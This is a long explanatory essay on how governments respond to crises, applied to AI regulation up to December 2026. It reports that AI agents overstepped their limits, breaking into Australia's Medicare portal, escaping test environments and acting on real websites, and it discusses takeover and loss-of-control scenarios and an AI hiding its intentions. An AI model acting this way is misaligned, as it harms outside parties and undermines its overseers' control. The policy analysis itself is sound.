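A permanent agency helps because its staff can defend a rule after the public has lost interest, as the FDA has done for the drug rules. But an agency also needs allies. Congress gave the consumer bureau its own source of money so that hostile legislators could not easily cut its budget. Its opponents still repealed its rules on car loans in 2018, and in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff.

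A rule seems better protected when some group gains enough from it to pay for defending it. Deposit insurance lets small banks compete with large ones for savers, and the banks fund it through premiums. Companies that have spent heavily on drug trials have little reason to let rivals skip them. Nobody gains in the same way from a limit on bonuses or a capital requirement. Coffee adds that the public cannot easily judge what leverage ratio is right, and that borrowers like easy credit as much as bankers do. The villains were clearer in the 1930s, which may be why the rules made then lasted longer.

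Political structure also affects how long reforms last. Coffee thinks Europe kept more of its post-2008 rules because no single party can win control of the European Union, so its laws are slow to pass and repeal. This would make bad laws hard to repeal too.

Romano proposes that emergency laws should expire after a few years unless Congress renews them. This would force legislators to look at the evidence once they were calm. But it would also give the industry another chance to defeat the laws, at the point in Coffee's cycle when the industry is strongest. Experience with expiry dates suggests that the better organised side wins. The ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Security agencies wanted to keep the temporary surveillance powers granted after the September 11 attacks, and Congress repeatedly renewed most of them.

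Balleisen and colleagues, in *Policy Shock* (2017), suggest creating permanent expert bodies to investigate the causes of crises and recommend changes. American aviation has had such a body for decades, the National Transportation Safety Board. It investigates crashes but does not write the safety rules, so it has less reason to defend them. A similar body could review an emergency law after three or four years, and the law would stay in force unless Congress voted to change it. Legislators would then get the evidence Romano wants them to see, and an industry could not end the law by blocking a vote.

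## How have governments responded to harms and warnings from AI?

Governments began trying to regulate advanced AI only around 2023, so it is too early to know which measures will last. But different kinds of event have prompted them to act, so their responses can be compared. In 2022 a new AI capability surprised the public. Two teenagers killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. In 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers but did little damage. That September, people inside the leading AI companies warned that their work could end in catastrophe.

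### A new capability

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people were using it two months later. Similar models had existed for more than two years, but few people outside the field had tried one. The release was therefore a little like *The Jungle* in showing the public something that specialists already knew. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed a letter asking companies to pause the training of stronger models for six months, but the companies carried on.

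In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments had shifted their focus to investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement.

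None of these agreements was binding. The American institute has since changed its name, and Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, points out that it belongs to an agency that writes voluntary standards and cannot regulate. President Biden signed an order on AI oversight in October 2023, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). A bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safer, but little came of the recommendation.

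The European Union did pass a binding law. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants. That draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Member states had begun to discuss such rules before ChatGPT came out, but negotiators wrote most of the present obligations in 2023. As with the American drug law of 1938, a trigger, in this case ChatGPT's release, led lawmakers to add an important part to a bill already under way.

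Enforcement took longer. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers only since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). ChatGPT had appeared three years and eight months earlier.

### Two teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Both families argued that the chatbots had made their children's despair worse. OpenAI denied responsibility, and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026.

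State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. The bill came after the first of these deaths to become widely known but before the second. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. Operators of companion chatbots must now have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

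The deaths had less effect on how strict the law was. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Congress has passed neither kind of law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed restrictions on AI companions for children, and NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) says protecting children is one of the few areas where the parties might agree. But a bipartisan children's online safety bill has stalled repeatedly.

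### State laws that came without a disaster

Three states have passed broader safety laws, none of them after a disaster. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked a group of experts for advice. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates, had endorsed.

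California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, protects employees who report dangers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028.

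The governors of California and New York signed their bills in 2025, before any of the agent incidents described below. The governor of Illinois signed before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the most important one. These laws are evidence that reform does not need a disaster. Someone who thinks it does could answer that these reforms are small, and the penalties support this. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, while the European Union can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European fine could be €300 million. As with most of the early reforms discussed above, the companies that might have blocked the state laws had fairly little to lose from them.

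### The executive order of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the strongest models up to 30 days before their release. The order seems to have been a response to new capabilities, since early access is mainly useful for finding out what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed in 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test models before release.

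The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. If so, the government created it quickly and without a vote in Congress, and a later president could end it just as quickly.

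### The Medicare breach

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One case led a national government to plan a new regulator.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent did not have the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for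 tips from the public.

OpenAI emailed the Australian government 83 days after an OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, and at least 29 days after OpenAI's own staff had recorded the incident. Government staff did not open the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September, he said that nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

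On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would legislate mandatory safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating there. The companies would have to allow independent tests of their models and report incidents to the government quickly, and a new regulator could impose large penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one idea from the review, which is to make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

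Some of this plan is older than the breach. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory rules for high-risk uses of AI. It dropped them in December 2025 and said it would rely on existing laws, according to Jose's *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). In July 2026, after the breach but before the government knew of it, Albanese's department opened an office to write national AI standards. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page describes copyright protection and mandatory requirements for large data centres, including their energy and water use. By early October a public consultation also covered safety rules and incident reports for companies training large models in Australia, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

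The government seems to have widened these plans in response to the breach, since a rule limited to training in Australia would not have covered an OpenAI model trained in the United States. It had dropped its plans for general AI rules only eleven months before the announcement, so it is hard to believe it would have proposed this regulator in November without the breach.

Albanese himself called the direct effects "minor", so the government was responding to very little harm. It was angry about the delay. After Chernobyl, too, governments agreed on early notification well before they agreed on reactor safety. A duty to report is an easy first step, because it places little burden on honest companies and even the companies' allies find it awkward to oppose. The independent tests will be harder to carry out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where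 the government will find people who can do them.

Existing American law might not have helped the victim of the breach. California's SB 53 mostly defines a serious incident as one that kills or injures someone or shows a much greater risk of catastrophe, and companies report these incidents to a state agency rather than to the victim. A legislature could have noticed this gap in advance, but the breach made it obvious.

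Australia also has reasons to regulate the companies lightly. It wants them to build data centres, and OpenAI is helping to build a very large one near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Parliament will not consider the safety legislation until 2027, and the bill could get weaker before then.

The agent incidents are also the first serious test of the European Union's new powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the European law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Because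 the law predates these incidents, officials have to decide how to use an existing institution, much as the American nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island.

### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time key people who were staying at Anthropic agreed in public, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

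Members of Congress began to promote AI bills with new energy, although no deadly disaster had occurred that week. Nearly all the bills were old. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a vote on a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, which they had introduced a year earlier. Their letter cited the agent incidents as well as the warnings, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted an existing bill that would require companies to build in a way for people to switch off their AI systems.

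The most detailed proposal was the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had circulated in draft in June and introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's requirements, with heavier duties for larger developers. NPR reported that party leaders had greeted it and several other proposals "with a shrug".

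Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) similarly suggests that when the parties work together now, it is usually because of a crisis. Its examples are laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and the COVID-19 pandemic. These examples are weak because the infrastructure law, for instance, would not have prevented either event.

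Congress did not pass a law in September 2026 either. The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November election, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, indicated that it would not act before leaving. He told the companies they could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action, though NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to win at least one chamber.

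One of the hardest disputes is over who should regulate AI. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The Trump administration and many Republican leaders want federal rules to replace state ones because a company cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules, which also gives companies a reason to want a federal law. Many Democrats and some Republicans fear that Congress would cancel the state laws and put little in their place.

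By early December the bills were still in committee. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, were starting a group on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause the development of advanced AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Baird had suggested an expert commission that would report within six months so the new Congress could use its findings. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

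Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but a law is not guaranteed, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Some critics also doubt that a law would do much good. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, argues that technology companies write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them, which is a version of capture theory. The companies' leaders have asked for regulation, perhaps partly for commercial reasons, as DuPont did in 1986. Large AI companies may find audits easier to afford than small ones.

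### What the companies changed

The companies responded faster than any legislature. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Raine's parents sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, which went further than SB 243 requires.

OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it now trains these models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access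 for all its internal evaluations after finding that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

These voluntary measures deal directly with what went wrong, and the people who wrote them understood the systems. But a company can undo them without telling anyone, and may be more likely to if a rival is catching up. A lawsuit, a threatened investigation or an expected law gives the company a reason to keep them, so legal and voluntary changes can complement each other.

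### Which explanation fits best?

| Trigger | Response | Did the proposal come first? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Summits and safety institutes | Mostly no | Not binding |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | EU rules for general-purpose models | The wider act did, but most of these rules did not | Enforceable since August |
| Teenagers' deaths, 2024 and 2025 | California's SB 243 | After the first death, before the second | In force |
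| No single event | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Not applicable, though SB 53 grew out of a 2024 bill | One in force, two from January 2027 |
| New capabilities, probably | US executive order, June 2026 | Yes, as voluntary testing | In use, little published |
| Medicare breach, disclosed September 2026 | Australian safety regulator | In part, but the government had dropped it | Announced, no law yet |
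| Insiders' warnings, September 2026 | Bills in Congress | Yes, in most cases | No law yet |

Limited attention best explains the timing of these responses. Within a week of Coxon's resignation, politicians were promoting bills that their leaders had ignored in July, although the resignation had not made the technology more dangerous or regulation cheaper. The Medicare breach did little harm but was easy to picture. In both cases a policy window seems to have opened, and people with proposals ready used it.

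Attention does not explain why Congress has still passed nothing. The argument over state laws looks more like a war of attrition, in which Democrats had good reason to hold out in September because they expected to be stronger by January. If Congress passes a law in 2027, the election may have contributed as much as the warnings. Neither attention nor attrition explains the state safety laws very well. Their sponsors had no disaster to point to, and they succeeded after reducing what the companies stood to lose.

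Comparing the four kinds of trigger is risky because there are so few examples of each. The two deaths led to a binding law within about a year of Garcia's lawsuit, and the warnings have not yet led to one. But the deaths concerned a narrow problem in a state whose governor's party controlled the legislature. The Australian case also stands out from many other agent incidents partly because the victim was a government.

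Governments have not finished responding. Australia has no bill before parliament, the European Commission has not announced its investigations, and nobody has yet seen how New York will enforce its law. Only three months have passed since Coxon resigned. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years after the panic of 1907, so the lack of a US federal law in December 2026 is weak evidence that none will come.

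## How far can past crises predict the response to a transformative technology?

After the AI incidents and resignations of 2026, Australia promised a regulator, but Congress passed no law in response. People who expect AI to become far more dangerous disagree about how governments would respond to a worse incident. Some hope for a warning shot, a lesser event that would reveal the danger and make governments act in time, as the sinking of the *Titanic* led them to require enough lifeboats. Others think the history of factories and ocean liners is a poor guide to a technology that could do permanent harm.

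### Why a warning shot might work

A politician who wants to restrict AI today has to justify visible sacrifices to prevent a danger that many voters regard as science fiction. Once an AI system has done serious harm, they only have to argue for preventing a repeat. Governments might then consider measures that now seem impossible, such as pausing the training of the strongest models.

People who hold this view also think warning shots have become more likely, because companies replace their models every few months and each model is much better at some tasks than at others. A system that is good at hacking but bad at judging its own chances might try something drastic and fail in public. Early writers on AI risk often imagined a single system that would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win, which would leave no earlier failure to serve as a warning.

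Leaders might act without a warning shot if they see that the danger threatens them personally. The legislators who put off drug and factory laws ran little risk of dying from bad medicine or in a locked factory. An AI catastrophe could kill leaders as easily as anyone else, so they might come to treat the risk like the threat of war. London's sewers offer some support for this, since Parliament paid for them soon after the smell of the Thames reached its own rooms.

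Nuclear weapons are a better test, and the result is mixed. Governments learned of the danger from physicists' calculations years before anyone had seen an atomic explosion, and they responded by trying to build the bomb first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including several that cover early attempts at control. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret, but had limited success at best. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries did agree in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but by then each could destroy the other. Leaders who feel threatened may therefore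 act early, but they may fear a rival more than they fear the technology.

### Eight tests for a warning shot

In 2026 some supporters of a halt to advanced AI proposed eight tests that an event would have to pass to succeed as a warning shot. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone starts with a pathogen an AI model helped to design.

| Test | Question | Pandemic started with AI's help |
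|---|---|---|
| Likely | Could it plausibly happen? | Uncertain, because companies try to block such requests |
| Timely | Would there still be time to act? | Uncertain, because governments might be overwhelmed while AI companies kept working |
| Visceral | Would people feel its force? | Yes |
| Sudden | Would it happen quickly? | Mostly, though COVID-19 took months to spread |
| Unexpected | Would it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Yes |
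| Attributed | Would people see AI as the cause? | Probably not |
| Backlash | Would they want less AI as a result? | Probably not |
| Response available | Is a workable policy ready? | Depends on work done beforehand |

It would be hard to attribute a pandemic to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and even if they could show that someone had engineered a new virus, they would also have to show that AI had made a difference. The best evidence might be in a company's chat records, which the company may have deleted. If the culprit had run a model on a private computer, there might be no records at all.

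A backlash might not follow even if everyone blamed AI. Companies could argue that the world now needed better AI to design vaccines and detect the next outbreak. Governments might sensibly spend on vaccines and ventilation, and leave AI development alone.

The tests are stricter than the historical record justifies, however. Thalidomide would fail the test of suddenness, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal was hardly visceral, yet governments responded to both. How many tests an event must pass makes a great difference. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The chance that it passes all eight is

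0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

but the chance that it passes at least six is about 80%. Some tests also matter more than others. If nobody connects a disaster with AI, it gives them no reason to regulate AI, however frightening it is.

### Would people recognise the warning?

Sceptics also argue that people need some understanding of a danger before they can see an event as a warning. Suppose software controlling hospital equipment kills patients in several cities. Reporters might first hear of a power cut in one hospital and a faulty update in another, and each hospital's lawyers would favour the explanation that protected their client. By the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on a different one or lost interest.

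The earlier cases fit this argument quite well. The FDA could explain at once why the law had failed to stop Elixir Sulfanilamide, because its officials had been describing the law's gaps for four years. Americans who already disagreed about guns drew opposite lessons from the Sandy Hook school shooting. Campaigners conclude that people must do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not they expect a warning shot.

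*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive. Any warning shot would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, they might decide that the real problem was terrorists with access to AI, and let AI companies continue their work.

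The essay compares this with the response to COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, but by August 2025 governments had done little jointly to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. The essay also describes the world's response to earlier warning signs from AI as "a collective shrug". That description was fair when the essay was published, but less so after Australia's announcement and the burst of activity in Congress in September 2026.

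### Alarm can speed up a race

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had already read about Soviet hydrogen bombs and a long-range missile test that August without much alarm. A satellite passing overhead made the same facts frightening, and within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a law to train more scientists. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, was about three times its level before Sputnik.

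Sputnik passes most of the eight tests. It was sudden and surprising, and nobody doubted who had launched it. But Americans feared falling behind, so they built rockets faster instead of restricting them. AI could easily cause the same alarm. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, the investor Marc Andreessen described it as AI's "Sputnik moment" without calling for restraint.

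An event is more likely to bring restraint if it makes people fear the technology itself, as Chernobyl did. If an AI system gets out of its developer's control, every country in an AI race may see the race as foolish. But generals will probably ask for more AI if a rival wins a battle with it.

### How AI companies may get used to warning signs

Organisations can also lose a warning through familiarity, as NASA did with the damaged seals on the space shuttle. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are open to the same drift. They identify four causes:

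- Production pressure: the people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- False assurance: each release without a catastrophe seems to show that the next will be safe too.
- Structural secrecy: the people who find a problem work in a different part of the company from those who decide.
- Weak oversight: outside inspectors come to rely on the company they inspect.

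Their clearest example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing wanted to fit larger engines to an old design without making airlines retrain their pilots in simulators, so it added software that could push the plane's nose down. Engineers gradually gave this software more control over the plane and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. One plane crashed in 2018 and another in 2019 after the software responded to faulty readings.

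Like Boeing, AI companies mostly write, test and enforce their own safety policies. But Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove drift is happening, because the full evidence usually appears only after a disaster. A company that loosens a rule may have become careless, or may have learned that the rule was unnecessary. They suggest checking whether changes to a safety policy follow new evidence about safety, which would suggest learning, or a rival's release, which would suggest drift. Anyone could begin this test now, since the companies have published several versions of their policies.

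There are also reasons to expect less drift at AI companies than at NASA. They employ many people to work on AI's risks, and some of the companies publish their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic did not treat the break-ins by their agents in 2026 as normal.

### Disasters that leave no historians

Historians can study only disasters that somebody survived. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 isolated societies each develop a dangerous technology. In 400 of them the first disaster is survivable and leads to reform, in 300 it kills everyone, and the other 300 never have one. Historians in the surviving societies would know only of the 400 survivable disasters, so all the first disasters on record would be survivable, when only about 57% of the 700 first disasters were. Their records would be the same if first disasters had killed everyone in another 3,000 societies.

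Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that it biases estimates of risk. One argument for this position is that survival is evidence against first disasters being nearly always fatal, because if they were, hardly anyone would be alive. This is reasonable for dangers people have lived with for a long time, but having survived steam boilers and nuclear reactors is little evidence about whether we would survive the first disaster from a new technology such as superintelligence.

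Survivorship bias matters for the few dangers that could end a civilisation, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and possibly AI. Contaminated medicine could never have wiped out the United States, so we can trust that the record of such poisonings isn't missing cases in which the society didn't survive.

Near misses can partly replace disasters as warnings, because people survive them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But the public did not learn about it until the 1990s, so it could not serve as a warning at the time. If a company or government hid a near miss with AI, the public would be unable to learn from it for the same reason.

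### Choosing what to compare AI with

Very few technologies have changed the world as much as people expect AI to, and which ones count is debatable. Suppose a researcher picks five and finds that governments controlled three of them in time. Even if the five were a random sample, the true rate of timely control could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. They would not be random, because the researcher would already know how each case ended. This is selection on the outcome again, and the researcher could also change the list until it supported the desired conclusion.

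The history of nuclear technology alone can support almost any view of how societies respond to a transformative technology. It began with an arms race and a failed plan for international control, but it also produced a treaty against proliferation and detailed safety rules for power stations. Hatz notes that scholars of this history have warned that relying on a single case is risky, that the surviving records are biased, and that no one can know what would have happened otherwise. AI also differs from nuclear technology in important ways. Private companies build it, inspectors cannot detect software as they can uranium, and governments have no shared experience like Hiroshima.

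Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it can show people what not to try. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for instance, suggests that rivals will reject a treaty that seems to lock in one country's lead. Such lessons can improve a proposal, but they don't show how likely governments are to adopt it.

### Harm that people cannot undo or explain

The reforms described so far came after people had died, but still in time to protect everyone else, because the disasters were limited and investigators could find out what had gone wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a test in 1967, engineers traced the likely cause to damaged wiring near a leaking pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven missions NASA later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.

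Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that AI companies cannot investigate their failures like this. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly why it happened. Barkett and colleagues also fear that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from or learn from.

People do not always need a full explanation of a danger before taking precautions, though. A regulator can demand evidence that a product is safe without knowing how every unsafe product fails, as the FDA has done with new drugs since 1938. OpenAI did not have to understand why its agent broke into other computers before removing the agent's internet access. Such precautions work best while people can still contain the system, so they do not resolve the concern about a superintelligence.

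Less dramatic events than an explosion or a plague can also cause irreversible harm. A company that releases a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Lawmakers can ban further releases, but the copies already downloaded would remain in circulation.

### Could AI progress outpace the law?

Laws have followed disasters after anything from three months to six years. Meanwhile, AI is improving at an increasing rate. In November 2026, METR, which independently evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed internal data and interviewed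 about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. For this range, the table shows what would happen if governments took as long to respond as they did in earlier cases. It converts each delay into the number of months that the AI progress made during it would have taken at the earlier pace.

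| From the trigger to the law | Actual months | At 1.1 times the earlier pace | At twice | At 2.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide reports to the 1962 drug amendments | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide to the 1938 act | 8½ | 9 | 17 | 25 |
| *Titanic* to the safety convention | 21 | 23 | 42 | 61 |
| ChatGPT to the EU's powers over general-purpose models | 44 | 48 | 88 | 128 |
| Panic of 1907 to the Federal Reserve Act | 74 | 81 | 148 | 215 |

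If Anthropic kept up its doubled pace and a new law took as long as the *Titanic* convention, the company would make as much progress before the law arrived as it used to make in three and a half years. It would make even more if progress sped up further, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation could put AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away.

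Progress looks faster when measured by the length of task that AI can complete, which METR judges by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling about every 3.5 months in recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. At that rate, it would double six times in the 21 months between the *Titanic* and the convention, making the tasks 64 times as long. METR's choice of tasks may account for part of this trend, according to the post.

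Fast progress also makes rules harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities models use in AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. A law that applies only to models above some level of ability needs a test that can still distinguish those models from the rest.

But legislators do not have to update a law for every new model if they write it broadly. The drug act of 1938 covered medicines that nobody had yet invented, because it required evidence of safety for any new drug. Governments can also act faster when they already have the necessary powers than when they have to create them after a disaster. The US Commerce Department needed no new law to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

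### Would people still have the power to demand reform?

In Victorian Britain, workers helped to win reforms because employers needed their labour and rulers feared their anger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove both reasons to listen to workers. A strike does little harm to a company that can use machines instead. A government that taxes AI profits has less need of educated, productive citizens. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated weapons and surveillance could let them suppress protests without relying on people who might refuse.

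The model of the franchise that Acemoglu and Robinson proposed shows how much this could matter. In the earlier example, poor people earned 50 a year and would each have 60 after a revolution. Suppose now that a revolution succeeds with probability s, and that those who fail end up with nothing. They would revolt only if

60 × s > 50

which means that s must be above 83%. A police force that could stop one revolution in five would be enough to remove the threat, and with it the rulers' reason to share power.

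A decline in people's influence over the economy and the state might never feel like a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues think people could grow richer, through investments or government payments, while losing this influence. There would be no disaster to prompt reform, and perhaps no hardship either. Government payments might even make the problem worse, because citizens who depend on the state for their income have less power to challenge it.

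Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with countries that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. Norway, an encouraging exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one. If institutions can outlast the conditions that created them, people may be able to secure their influence while they still have it. The essay *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. A strong public reaction to job losses could interrupt that progress if it came early enough.

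### What if AI is a normal technology?

Much of this worry depends on AI being unlike earlier inventions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is like them. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They think both optimists and pessimists picture AI as something like a separate species, and they reject that picture.

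*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes making a technology from using it. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then slowly change how they work. In slides on the argument, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and useful products. A model may do well on a test years before a hospital can rely on it. If AI spreads slowly, its harms should also appear gradually, and courts, insurers and regulators can correct them as they did with cars and medicines. Society would then rely on many small corrections rather than a single well-timed warning shot.

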